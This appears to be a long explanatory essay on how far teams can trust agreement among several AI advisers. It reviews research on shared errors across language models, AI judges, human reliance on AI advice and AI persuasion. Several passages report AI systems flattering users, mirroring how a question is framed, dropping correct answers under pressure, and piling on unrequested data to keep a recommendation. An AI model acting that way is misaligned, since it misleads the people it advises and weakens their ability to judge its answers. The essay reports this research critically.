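Researchers can use multiple-choice tests to measure how often models make the same mistake when answering in words. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the wrong answers. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared somewhat more errors, but models from different companies could also make nearly identical ones. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection.

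More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. This matters because two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions by chance. The models in these two studies are no longer current, but if the trend has continued, the leading systems of late 2026 will make fewer mistakes and share a larger proportion of them.

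In a newer test, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote does not show which one.

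The researchers conclude that majority voting does not help, which is true for a team that already knows which model is best. But the 15 models scored about 0.75 on average, and the vote beat 11 of them, so a team that doesn't know which adviser is best would do better to follow the majority than to pick one at random. Some of the models were also weak, the lowest scoring 0.577, so part of the vote's shortfall comes from them and not from shared mistakes.

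*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Independent voters of the same quality would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independence predicts 99.99%. Weak members explain less of these shortfalls than they would in a more uneven panel, because the nine models were all fairly close in accuracy.

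Kohli converts the overlap into a number of *effective votes*, k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the size of the panel and φ is the average correlation between two members' errors. φ is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. The measured average was 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, three advisers would be worth about 1.7, and a panel of any size would be worth less than 2.6. Some of the errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, since people often disagreed about them too. But the effective number of votes stayed between 2.0 and 2.5 on three sets of such questions and on a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

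These results suggest that the half-shared panel in the table is plausible. Sharing half of all answers amounts to an error correlation of 0.5. With Kohli's correlation of 0.39 instead, three agreeing advisers have a 78% chance of being right. This is only a rough estimate for questions about database capacity, because nobody has measured the correlation for them.

A study of business advice is closer to what a technical team asks for. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet 'trendslop,' the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, reports on research led by Esade Business School in Barcelona. The researchers gave seven models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, workplace dilemmas with two possible solutions, such as whether to use technology to automate jobs or to augment them. Over 15,000 simulations, the models usually clustered on the solution with the more fashionable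 associations, and they often kept to it when the researchers reworded the prompt or asked for pros and cons. The researchers named this tendency "trendslop".

The clustering suggests that the details of the company made little difference to the recommendation. If so, agreement among the seven is no evidence about any particular company. This does not prove that the advice was bad, because dilemmas of this kind have no answer key, and long-term thinking may well suit most companies. "Distributed" and "scalable" have been terms of praise for years, so the booking team has reason to wonder whether its two advisers would have recommended moving anyway. It can partly check this by asking the same question with a tenth of the traffic, since an adviser that still recommends the move was not relying on the traffic figures.

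Researchers have not fully settled why models from competing companies resemble each other so closely. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) lists the likely causes. Developers train on overlapping web text, use much the same training objective (predicting the next word) and then refine their models with similar methods.

### Finding shared mistakes without an answer key

All of these measurements required the right answers, which a team asking for advice does not have. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) describes a check that works without them. It uses pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, and nobody needs to know which. If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error.

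In tests on 15 models with openly available weights, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and a consistency check could prove that at least 11% were. Each pair of claims contained one true and one false claim, so half of what the models saw was false by design, and the 37% would not apply directly to ordinary advice. The check also cannot detect an error when both models reject the true claim and accept the false one, because their answers are as consistent as correct ones. It can therefore detect fewer errors in models that are better at staying consistent.

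The booking team could ask each adviser in one conversation whether the server will carry next year's load, and in a separate conversation whether it will fail to. An adviser that says yes to both has no settled view, and the team can discount its vote. An adviser that passes this test may still be wrong. The researchers also trained detectors on the models' internal activity, which ranked suspicious agreements fairly well on familiar kinds of question but much less well on new ones. However, customers of commercial AI services generally have no access to that activity.

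### What makes a second answer more independent

Choosing advisers from different developers helps less than a team might hope. When Gorbett and colleagues paired models from different families, the correlation between the models' errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the models' internal activity, and rose slightly with another. In the Colombian test, Claude Opus's answers were more like Gemini's than Claude Sonnet's, even though both Claude models come from the same developer.

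Accuracy usually matters more than variety. If one adviser is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions and another on 5%, both will be wrong on 0.5% of them if their errors are independent, and on at most 5% if they are not, because they cannot share more errors than the better adviser makes. A team that replaces a strong adviser with a weaker one for variety may therefore end up with more shared errors.

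Giving advisers different evidence makes their answers more independent than using different brands of AI does. Goldman describes two ways a second believer can add weight to a conclusion, one of which is to reach it by a route that bypasses the first believer, as two eyewitnesses or two separate experiments do. The booking team could give one adviser the server's own load measurements and ask another to work only from published accounts of companies with similar traffic. If both expect the server to last, a fault in the measurements cannot explain the second adviser's answer. However, each adviser then works with less evidence than the team could have given it. For the best single answer, it makes more sense to give one strong adviser all the evidence and use the divided evidence as a check.

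AI systems can also make the same mistake because they were given the same incomplete prompt. Several of the hardest questions in the Colombian test referred to an official document that the models had not received, and nearly all the models got those questions wrong. Similarly, if an hourly report causes most of the load and the team never mentions it, the omission would mislead every system on a panel in the same way, even if different companies made them.

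Other measures produce more answers without much more evidence. Repeated runs of one model are the clearest case. Sasahara and colleagues point out that such runs can be statistically independent but still reflect the habits of a single model. If a model recommends moving in nine runs out of ten, fifty runs will only measure that rate more precisely. If the model usually gets a question wrong, more runs make a wrong majority more certain. The team can't detect this from the votes, because a model that is right 90% of the time and one that is wrong 90% of the time produce the same split. Repeating the question is still worth a minute, since a recommendation that changes from run to run deserves little weight.

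Personas have the same weakness. Telling a model to answer as a cautious database administrator and then as an ambitious startup founder can bring up considerations that a single answer would leave out. But both personas draw on what the same model learned about databases, including its mistakes. Kohli found that using three different prompts and two randomness settings barely changed the panel's effective number of votes, though the study did not test personas. Agreement among three personas is probably not much stronger evidence than one persona's answer.

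People often paste one adviser's answer into another and ask whether it is right. The second adviser then no longer answers independently, and in experiments that Sasahara and colleagues cite, models gave up correct answers when told that their peers had answered differently. But Goldman's other way of adding weight does depend on the first expert's answer. A second expert can examine the first one's reasons, look for objections the first never considered, and agree only after those objections fail. An adviser that finds a mistaken growth rate in another's reasoning has done some of this checking, while one that replies "Yes, this is a sound recommendation" may have done none. It is safer to collect every answer before showing the advisers each other's reasoning.

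### An AI system as referee

When a panel of three advisers splits two to one, a team can ask another AI system to decide. If this referee works out its own answer and sides with whoever agrees, it is only adding a fourth vote. If each adviser, including the referee, is independently right 70% of the time, a three-to-one vote gives the majority an 84% chance of being right, while a two-to-two vote returns the team to an even chance. If the referee shares the others' mistakes, the 84% is too high.

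Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models' answers. That model overrated weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

Using a judge model from a different company does not fully solve the problem. Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark free-text answers and found that every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. One version of Alibaba's Qwen marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored ten percentage points higher on the multiple-choice version of the test.

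Referees also differ in how strict they are, so a single referee's approval depends partly on which one the team asked. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), a study of AI judges in merchant risk assessment, found biases ranging from −0.33 to +0.77 on its scale. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated their own work harshly, so a team cannot correct for bias by assuming that every model favors its own work.

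More elaborate ways of counting a panel's votes help little either. Kohli tested two established methods that give more weight to better judges. Even with access to the correct answers, they closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and one with independent judges.

A referee is more useful when it explains why the advisers disagree than when it decides who is right. If it reports that they differ only in the traffic growth they assumed, the team can check those assumptions with its sales colleagues. This is useful even if the referee knows no more about databases than the advisers do. Debate between AI systems is a more organised form of the same idea, but it needs separate evidence that it works.

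### Decisions with more than two options

Few technical decisions are yes-or-no choices. The booking team could move to a distributed database, rent a larger server, add read-only copies of the database, or rewrite the hourly report.

In theory, agreement is much stronger evidence when there are more options, because independent advisers that are wrong would tend to choose different answers. If there are ten options, each adviser is right 70% of the time, and wrong answers are spread evenly over the other nine, three advisers that agree would be right 99.9% of the time. But this depends entirely on wrong answers being spread out, and the measurements show that they rarely are. The Colombian questions had four options each, and models that answered wrongly mostly chose the same wrong option. If all the wrong answers fall on one attractive option, the figure drops back to 93%, and any dependence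 between the advisers would lower it further. Goel and colleagues note that measures recording only whether each adviser was right are also misleading here, because they count two models that are wrong in different ways as agreeing.

The way a team groups the options can decide the vote. If three of seven advisers recommend a distributed database, two recommend a larger server and two recommend adding read-only copies of the current database, the distributed database gets the most votes. But if the team asked the same panel only whether to move to a distributed database, the panel would vote no by four to three, because the other four advisers would all keep the existing system in some form.

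A panel can also agree on the best of the options it was given when the right one is missing. In the Colombian test, models tended to miss questions whose correct answer was "none of the above" or "both", and chose a concrete, plausible option instead. A team that asks which database to move to may get the same answer from every adviser, even if they would all have recommended against moving had the question allowed for it.

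The jury theorem does not apply to the company's priorities, because no option there is correct in itself. A vote on them would at most show which priorities the advisers tend to assume. Counting votes also discards the reasons behind them. Sasahara and colleagues recommend keeping a minority answer visible if it identifies a potentially serious risk, even when a system presents one combined answer. If six advisers recommend a migration and the seventh asks what hourly job the server runs, the team should look into that question before counting votes.

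## What do people do when several AI systems advise them?

Most experiments on how people respond to a vote among advisers follow a design that psychologists first used with human advisers, the *judge-advisor system*. A participant, the "judge", answers a question and often rates their confidence. The experimenter then shows the advice, and the participant answers again. The experimenter knows the right answer, so the change between the two answers shows whether the advice helped.

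### Measuring reliance

The simplest measure of reliance is how often people's final answers match the advice, but this includes cases where they already agreed with it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that many researchers therefore use the *switch fraction*, which is how often people change their first answer to adopt the advice. This is a better measure, but it does not show whether switching was wise.

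Two further rates distinguish under-reliance from over-reliance. When a judge and an adviser disagree on a question with two possible answers, exactly one of them is right. The first rate is how often judges switch to the adviser's answer in these disagreements when the adviser is right, and a low rate indicates under-reliance. The second is how often they keep their own answer when the adviser is wrong, and a low rate indicates over-reliance.

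The two rates need to be read together. Someone who always follows advice scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, someone who never follows it scores 0 and 1, and someone who decides by tossing a coin scores 0.5 on both. All three pairs add up to 1, because each person switches just as often when the advice is wrong as when it is right. A sum clearly above 1 means that the person can, to some extent, tell good advice from bad.

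### Panels of one, three and five

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, used this design to study panels of AI advisers. They recruited 348 people through a crowdsourcing site, and each made 50 predictions of one kind. Some predicted whether a person in old US census data earned more than $50,000, some whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and some whether a speed-dater would want to meet their partner again. The advisers were decision trees, simple programs that predict by running a series of tests on the data. Each tree was right in exactly 70% of cases, and GPT-4o wrote a short explanation for each prediction. Before seeing any advice, participants were right 64% of the time.

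Three advisers helped more than one on two of the three tasks. Average accuracy on the income task was 73.7% with three advisers and 70.6% with one, and median accuracy on the dating task was 68% with three and 64% with one. The number of advisers made no significant difference to accuracy in predicting reoffending. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task, although each group had only about 30 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit. Even with three advisers, the typical participant in the dating task did slightly worse than the 70% they would have scored by copying any one adviser every time.

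How the advisers voted made much more difference than how many there were. The table gives the two rates for panels of three.

| Task | Vote of the three advisers | Switched to a correct majority | Kept a correct answer against a wrong majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unanimous | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| Income | Split | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Reoffending | Unanimous | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Reoffending | Split | 0.31 | 0.75 |
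| Dating | Unanimous | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Dating | Split | 0.37 | 0.65 |

In the income task, people who were right kept their answer against a unanimous panel only about a fifth of the time. When one adviser took their side, they kept it 60% of the time. But a dissenter also made them much less likely to accept a majority that was right. The two rates add up to between 0.91 and 1.11 in every row, so participants could barely tell a right panel from a wrong one. They were mostly responding to the vote. (The sums are approximate, because each rate is an average over participants.)

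Tsuchiya and Baba recommend showing people minority views because dissent reduces the pressure to conform. Their figures support this where over-reliance is the main concern. Accuracy rose on all three tasks after people saw a split panel of three, but dissent did not make people noticeably better at recognizing when the majority was wrong.

With five advisers, a four-to-one vote still improved accuracy on every task, but a three-to-two vote did not significantly improve it on any. In the income task, people switched to a correct majority 99% of the time when all five advisers agreed, 80% when four did and 31% when only three did. Their confidence also fell after a three-to-two vote. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion and too much conflicting information.

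People gave a majority of one less weight than a single adviser. When they disagreed with a single adviser in the income task, they switched 54% of the time, compared with 44% for a two-to-one majority and 30% for three-to-two. The order was the same in the other two tasks. Some caution about a near-even split is reasonable, since a majority of one among independent, equally accurate advisers is no stronger evidence than a single adviser. People may also have been right to give it less weight than a single adviser, because advisers probably split more often on hard cases, where the majority is less reliable.

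Participants reported little pressure from the advisers, with average ratings below 2 on a scale from 0 to 6 in every group. Several wrote that they had treated the majority opinion as evidence, though others felt they had to go along with it. For 88 of the 348 participants, the researchers gave the advisers faces, names and a conversational tone, but this changed neither accuracy nor reliance.

None of the experiment's tasks involved engineering. The participants were online workers, mostly in Asia, who made quick predictions about strangers and could not question the advisers. The exact rates would surely differ for a team choosing a database, but its members would probably also tend to treat unanimity as a sign of reliability. The booking team's advisers split two to one. In the experiment, participants who disagreed with such a majority usually kept their first answer. If the team behaves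 similarly, its decision may depend more on what its members thought before they asked than on the advice.

### Second opinions, offered and requested

Earlier experiments tested what happens when people see one AI recommendation and then a second opinion. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked people to decide whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. An AI model also judged each review and got 15 right. Participants did not record an answer before seeing the AI's, so over-reliance here means giving the same wrong answer as the AI, even if the person would have made that mistake alone. Under-reliance means giving a different answer when the AI was right.

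In the first experiment, with 428 people, some participants always saw another person's opinion beside the AI's. They followed the AI less often when it was wrong, but also less often when it was right. People did not follow the AI more when the other person agreed with it, but they followed it less when the other person disagreed, whether or not the AI was right.

These two effects roughly cancelled out. Among participants whose second opinions agreed with the AI most often, over-reliance fell by about 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by about 6. But the AI was wrong on only a quarter of the reviews, so the fall in over-reliance raised overall accuracy by about 3 points, while the rise in under-reliance lowered it by about 4.5. The net change was not statistically significant. If the effects stayed the same size, automatic second opinions would improve accuracy only when the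 first adviser was right less than about two-thirds of the time. Lu and colleagues similarly suggest that second opinions are more likely to reduce accuracy when the AI is more accurate.

The second opinions had this effect even when they were often wrong. Lu and colleagues' agreement rates imply that the three groups of people who supplied them were right about 72%, 52% and 42% of the time. The last group did worse than a coin flip would, yet participants relied on the AI least when the second opinions came from that group.

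In the second experiment, some of the 516 participants were told that the second opinion came from another AI model. The opinions were the same as before, and the label made no significant difference. Under-reliance rose in all four groups that saw second opinions, and two of those groups were significantly less accurate than people who saw only the first AI's answer.

In the third experiment, some of the 336 participants could click a button to request a second opinion. Only about a third of those who had the button ever used it. As a group, people with the button still rejected more of the AI's right answers, and they did not follow significantly fewer of its wrong ones. The researchers then compared the 31 people who had asked at least once, and whose second opinions usually agreed with the AI, with similar people who had no button. Those who asked followed the AI's wrong answers 47% of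 the time, compared with 61% for those without the button, and did not reject significantly more of its right answers. The 44 people who requested opinions that usually disagreed with the AI again followed fewer of its wrong answers but rejected more of its right ones.

This is encouraging but weak evidence for asking a second adviser only when something seems doubtful. It comes from 31 people who chose to ask, and matching them on age, education and similar traits cannot rule out that they were more careful. The benefit would also depend on people doubting the AI at the right moments. Participants requested opinions slightly more often when the AI was wrong, but that difference could have been chance, and a novice has even less basis for doubt.

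### "Cognitive surrender"

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. Its three experiments tested 1,372 people on puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In a well-known puzzle of this type, 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, and people have to work out how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets. Many answer 100 minutes, but the right answer is 5.

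Participants solving puzzles could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time. In the first experiment, participants consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles, and followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. Across all three experiments, participants who received a wrong answer from the chatbot adopted it 73.2% of the time.

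These rates overstate how often the chatbot changed anyone's mind. The researchers did not record people's answers before they consulted it, and people without the chatbot got only 45.8% of the puzzles right, so many who "followed" a wrong answer might have given it anyway. Comparing accuracy gives a better estimate. People with the chatbot were right on 31.5% of the puzzles where it was set to be wrong, about 14 percentage points lower than people without it. They consulted it on only about half of those puzzles, so if it had no effect on the rest, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the ones where they did.

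The chatbot also helped people on the puzzles where it was set to be right, raising their accuracy to 71.0%. Average accuracy across the two kinds of puzzle was about 51%, so people did slightly better with an adviser that was wrong half the time than with none. However, their confidence rose from 65% to 77%, which was more than their accuracy rose, and it did not fall significantly when they happened to receive more wrong answers.

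In another experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a lottery and told them after every puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they received from the chatbot, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, so they had become better at telling right from wrong answers, not just more suspicious. Even so, they solved only 45.5% of the puzzles when the chatbot was set to be wrong, compared with 64.2% when they worked without it.

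The participants received money and feedback together, so the experiment cannot show which one helped. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes another 2026 experiment, which used a model that was usually wrong. Paying people raised their accuracy from 9% to 16%, and the rate at which they admitted not knowing from 3% to 8%. Without AI, the figures were 27% and 44%. Motivation alone therefore seems to help only a little.

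### Rejecting good advice

People also ignore advice that would have helped them. In Tsuchiya and Baba's reoffending task, participants with one adviser switched only 36% of the time when it correctly contradicted them. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reviews earlier research in which experts tended to rely on AI too little and novices too much. For example, experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis.

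In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people without professional training to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, with help from an AI that was right on 80% of the examples. When the AI gave a wrong verdict without an explanation, the tutors answered wrongly 66% of the time and the others about 76%. Without AI, the two groups had been wrong on such examples about 52% and 54% of the time.

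The tutors thus overrode more of the bad advice, but also more of the good advice. Good advice was four times as common, so they were slightly less accurate overall, at 71% compared with 75%. Both groups would have done better by always following the AI. Without AI, the tutors had been no better than the others, which suggests that their training had given them more confidence in their own judgement than this task justified. Experienced developers who have only built web pages could make the same mistake with a question about databases.

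People skilled at the task seem to use AI more selectively. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of expert quiz players working with AI, the players missed correct help on 3.9% of opportunities and let the AI mislead them on 1.7%. The more skilled players also matched their trust more closely to the AI's performance, with a gap of 8% compared with 22% for the less skilled.

People do not always follow an adviser they think well of. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants deciding how much to donate rated language models as more trustworthy and convincing than human advisers, but they gave similar amounts whether a model, a person or no one advised them. One explanation may be that the models adapted to each user's view, so their recommendations gave people little reason to change their minds.

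### When the first answer is only a guess

Most participants in these experiments could partly judge the question. Someone whose income predictions are right 64% of the time has some reason to defend them. A novice's first answer to a question about server capacity may be no better than a coin toss, so the novice does best by always following a reliable adviser. That person would score 1 and 0 on the two measures, which looks like complete over-reliance. A novice like this who keeps a correct answer against wrong advice does so only by luck.

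Novices lack the knowledge to notice that an adviser is usually wrong, so it would be a mistake to conclude that they should trust themselves more. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examined a similar situation. The researchers wrote two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, that people in a preliminary test got right only 47% of the time. Participants answered the questions and then discussed five of them with a language model, for up to five minutes each. The researchers had told the model to argue for the right answer in all, half or none of the early conversations, depending on the participant's group.

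Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation soon adjusted to the model's record. A model with a good record persuaded them 67% of the time, and one with a bad record 21%. Without that feedback, a consistently wrong model still persuaded them 48% of the time, and a consistently right one persuaded them no more often, at 38%. Arguments for correct answers were no more convincing than arguments for wrong ones, except to people who were already very confident of their answer. The researchers had instructed the models to defend false answers, which an ordinary adviser would not try to do, but the results suggest that people who are unsure learn little about an adviser from its arguments alone.

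The booking team will find out whether a fix for a nightly crash worked, but probably not whether it needed a migration. The experiments give little reason to expect that experience will correct how much the team trusts advice about migrations.

Information about the adviser can partly make up for missing feedback. In an experiment reported in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024), participants read transcripts of an old television game show and tried to pick which of three contestants was telling the truth. They did only slightly better than chance. They then saw an AI system's guesses and could switch to them. The AI was right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, depending on the group.

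People who did not know how accurate the worst adviser was followed it so often that they did significantly worse than they had alone. People who knew its accuracy relied on it less and avoided this drop in performance. The best adviser helped people whether or not they knew how good it was. According to Bhattacharya and colleagues, people relied too much on the weaker advisers because they expected AI to be better at the task than it was.

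Participants could use the accuracy figure even if they couldn't judge any of the answers, which is what a novice needs. But the figure measured the AI's accuracy on the same transcripts they saw, and a team asking about its own server has no comparable figure.

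## Can questioning AI systems, or having them debate, show which is right?

A team without results or accuracy figures to go by can still ask an adviser for an explanation, object to its answer, or have two advisers argue against each other. Each method takes a few minutes and requires no knowledge of the field. Courts use much the same methods on human witnesses.

Goldman allows that a novice who cannot judge an argument can still judge how well each side performs. If one expert answers every objection and her rival answers none, greater knowledge would explain the difference, though this sign can mislead. Goldman gives even less weight to quick, smooth replies, because a well-coached witness can produce them too.

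Quick replies are worth even less when they come from an AI system. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 6,923 participants that set AI systems against professional canvassers, world championship debaters and other people. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the human experts chose the issue, prepared in advance and could win £1,000. Their advantage seems to have come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that was limited to human speed and message length. The contests were not about engineering, but AI systems would reply just as fast in any subject. A human consultant who answers an objection at once has probably met it before, but an AI adviser answers at once even when it has no good answer.

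### Asking for an explanation

Language models can explain wrong answers in much the same style as right ones. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) classified the persuasion methods in explanations that three models wrote for the second-best answers to multiple-choice questions. Of 100 such explanations by GPT-4, 78 used logical argument and 46 appealed to evidence, while only a few relied on compliments or on what other people believe. A reader looking for signs of manipulation would have found mostly logic and evidence, which sound explanations also contain.

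*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 3,996 Americans talked to an AI model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the model to argue either for the theory or against it. It changed people's minds substantially in both directions, and those who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and more collaborative than those who heard the case against it. But true arguments produced more of the large changes of mind, and a later correction could undo the effect of the false ones.

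Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. A team can easily add the same instruction to its own prompts, but it only helps when the model would otherwise mislead people on purpose. If an adviser is simply mistaken about the limits of a PostgreSQL server, it will still give the wrong answer, because it treats that answer as accurate.

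*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could find the truth by hearing from a single AI expert. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, such as the risks of "mirror life". They then saw Claude Opus 4.5 defend one of the statements in a session that included questions and answers. The model defended each statement in separate runs. Participants were right 51% of the time before the session and 49% after it. Someone who believed everything the model said, or who tossed a coin, would have scored about 50%.

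Carro and colleagues' result suggests that the model's arguments did not help people work out when it was defending the false statement. A single adviser can still be useful, because an ordinary adviser argues for the answer it rates most likely. *Confirmation bias* (2025) mentions that other researchers have criticised experiments that assign the expert its side and then treat the result as a benchmark.

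A team gets more from an explanation by checking its claims than by judging how well it is presented. Suppose an adviser explains that the booking server will run out of capacity because it already handles 200 bookings a minute on Saturdays. The team can look that number up. If the real figure is 20, the team has caught a bad recommendation without knowing anything about databases. If the adviser says only that distributed systems "scale more gracefully", the explanation may be easier to read, but it contains no claim the team could check.

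### Objecting to the answer

Steven Randazzo and colleagues studied what happened when consultants at Boston Consulting Group pushed back on answers from GPT-4 that they doubted. The consultants had to recommend which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers had deliberately chosen a task beyond GPT-4's abilities, according to a summary by the website State of AI. The consultants checked facts, pointed out inconsistencies and proposed alternatives.

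Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes three stages in GPT-4's responses. It first added statistics and other support for its original conclusion. When consultants pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort and openness, but kept the conclusion. If they still objected, it used a wider range of appeals to its own credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the user. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output* adds that the model produced large amounts of unrequested data and analysis, which could overwhelm people into overriding their own judgement.

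Accounts of the study differ about its size. Walsh, writing for the business school where one of the researchers teaches, reports that 72 consultants tried to validate the model's output, and counts 4,339 prompts. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives 244 consultants, and Skills4Good AI adds that there were 132 validation attempts. These figures would be consistent if 244 consultants did the task and 72 of them made 132 validation attempts in total, but that is a guess.

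The choice of model and task matters more than the number of consultants. Stephen Downes notes in a critique that GPT-4 is a model from 2023. He also doubts that the business case had a correct answer, and if it had none, the model was not clearly wrong to stand by its recommendation. The study is also hard for a novice to learn from. If the task was beyond GPT-4, the consultants were mostly challenging flawed answers, and the model might have defended a correct answer in exactly the same way.

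Sycophancy produces the opposite failure, in which a model drops a correct answer because the user objects. *Persuade AIs*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an early case in which repeating a false claim was enough to mislead GPT-3.5 on questions so simple that GPT-4 answered nearly all of them correctly. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs*, note that more recent studies have also found models adopting false beliefs under persuasion.

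Carro and colleagues had newer models judge debates. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the true statement 85% of the time before reading a debate and 79% afterwards. Even though it had read the arguments for both sides, it gave up more right answers than it corrected wrong ones. The fall was just short of statistical significance, and GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading the debates. When similar AI judges discussed a question in a panel, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer switched to the right one. In mixed panels, this pattern reversed.

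An adviser may keep its answer under challenge whether or not the answer is right, and it may change its answer because it found a mistake or only because it was challenged. How much the team learns from a challenge depends on how often the adviser keeps its right answers compared with its wrong ones. The table uses invented figures and assumes that the adviser's first answers are right 70% of the time.

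| How the adviser responds to a challenge | Keeps right answers | Keeps wrong answers | Chance the first answer was right, if it persists | Chance the first answer was right, if it retreats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 95% | 95% | 70% | 70% |
| Compliant | 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Reconsiders well | 90% | 50% | 81% | 32% |
| Gives way more readily when right | 60% | 80% | 64% | 82% |

A team learns nothing from challenging the first two advisers, because each responds the same way whether it is right or wrong. When the third adviser retreats, its first answer was probably wrong. It is right at first and then retreats in 0.7 × 0.1 = 7% of cases, and wrong at first and then retreats in 0.3 × 0.5 = 15%, so its first answer was right in 7 of every 22 retreats, or 32%. If a team took the fourth adviser's retreat as an admission of error, it would usually be discarding a correct answer.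 A novice who sees a single reply cannot tell which of the four advisers gave it.

The tone of the reply does not help either. In the consulting study, GPT-4 could apologise and praise the user for being observant without changing its recommendation. To tell whether an adviser has changed its answer, a team should compare its recommendations before and after questioning.

The content of the objection also matters. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that tells a model that another option is the correct answer, usually with one of six kinds of persuasive appeal. The simplest version just repeats the claim, so a model that changes its answer has been given no reason to do so. "Are you sure?" also gives no reason, but "An hourly report causes 60% of the load" gives the adviser a fact that ought to change a forecast about the server. If the adviser then revises its recommendation,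 the team can ask which fact made the difference and check it.

### How two colleagues can both be told they are right

The wording of a question can put pressure on an adviser before anyone objects to its answer. Suppose two members of the booking team disagree. One asks an adviser, "Our single server is a serious risk for next summer. Shouldn't we move to a distributed database?" The other asks, "There are only four of us and nobody is on call. Wouldn't a distributed database be overkill?" Each may well get a thoughtful, detailed answer that agrees with them.

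Every sentence in both replies could be true, since a single server is a risk and a distributed database is a burden for a small team. Each colleague supplied the facts that favoured one side, presented a disputed point as settled, and signalled which answer they wanted. An adviser that never flattered anyone could still give them different answers because it received different facts, and sycophancy increases the difference.

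Knowing about the problem does not necessarily protect people from it. Tessa Forshaw studies thinking at the Harvard Graduate School of Education. *It took Claude two sentences to convince me I’d invented something new* (Forshaw, 2026) starts from her own experience to advise readers on using AI without letting it think for them.

An AI adviser can be what Goldman calls a "non-discriminating reflector" of its user, just as it can of another adviser, repeating their view whether or not it is right. Two colleagues who received different recommendations can check for this by each sending the other's question in a new conversation. If each recommendation follows the wording, whoever sends it, the adviser was responding to how they phrased the question.

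A better prompt gives all the facts that either colleague thinks relevant, names the options without ranking them, and does not reveal who prefers which. It can also ask what would make each option the right one. Writing such a prompt together takes perhaps ten minutes, and the colleagues often spend most of that time discovering that they had different facts in mind. The answer can still be wrong, but it will not simply repeat the opinion of whoever typed the question.

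### Setting two advisers to argue

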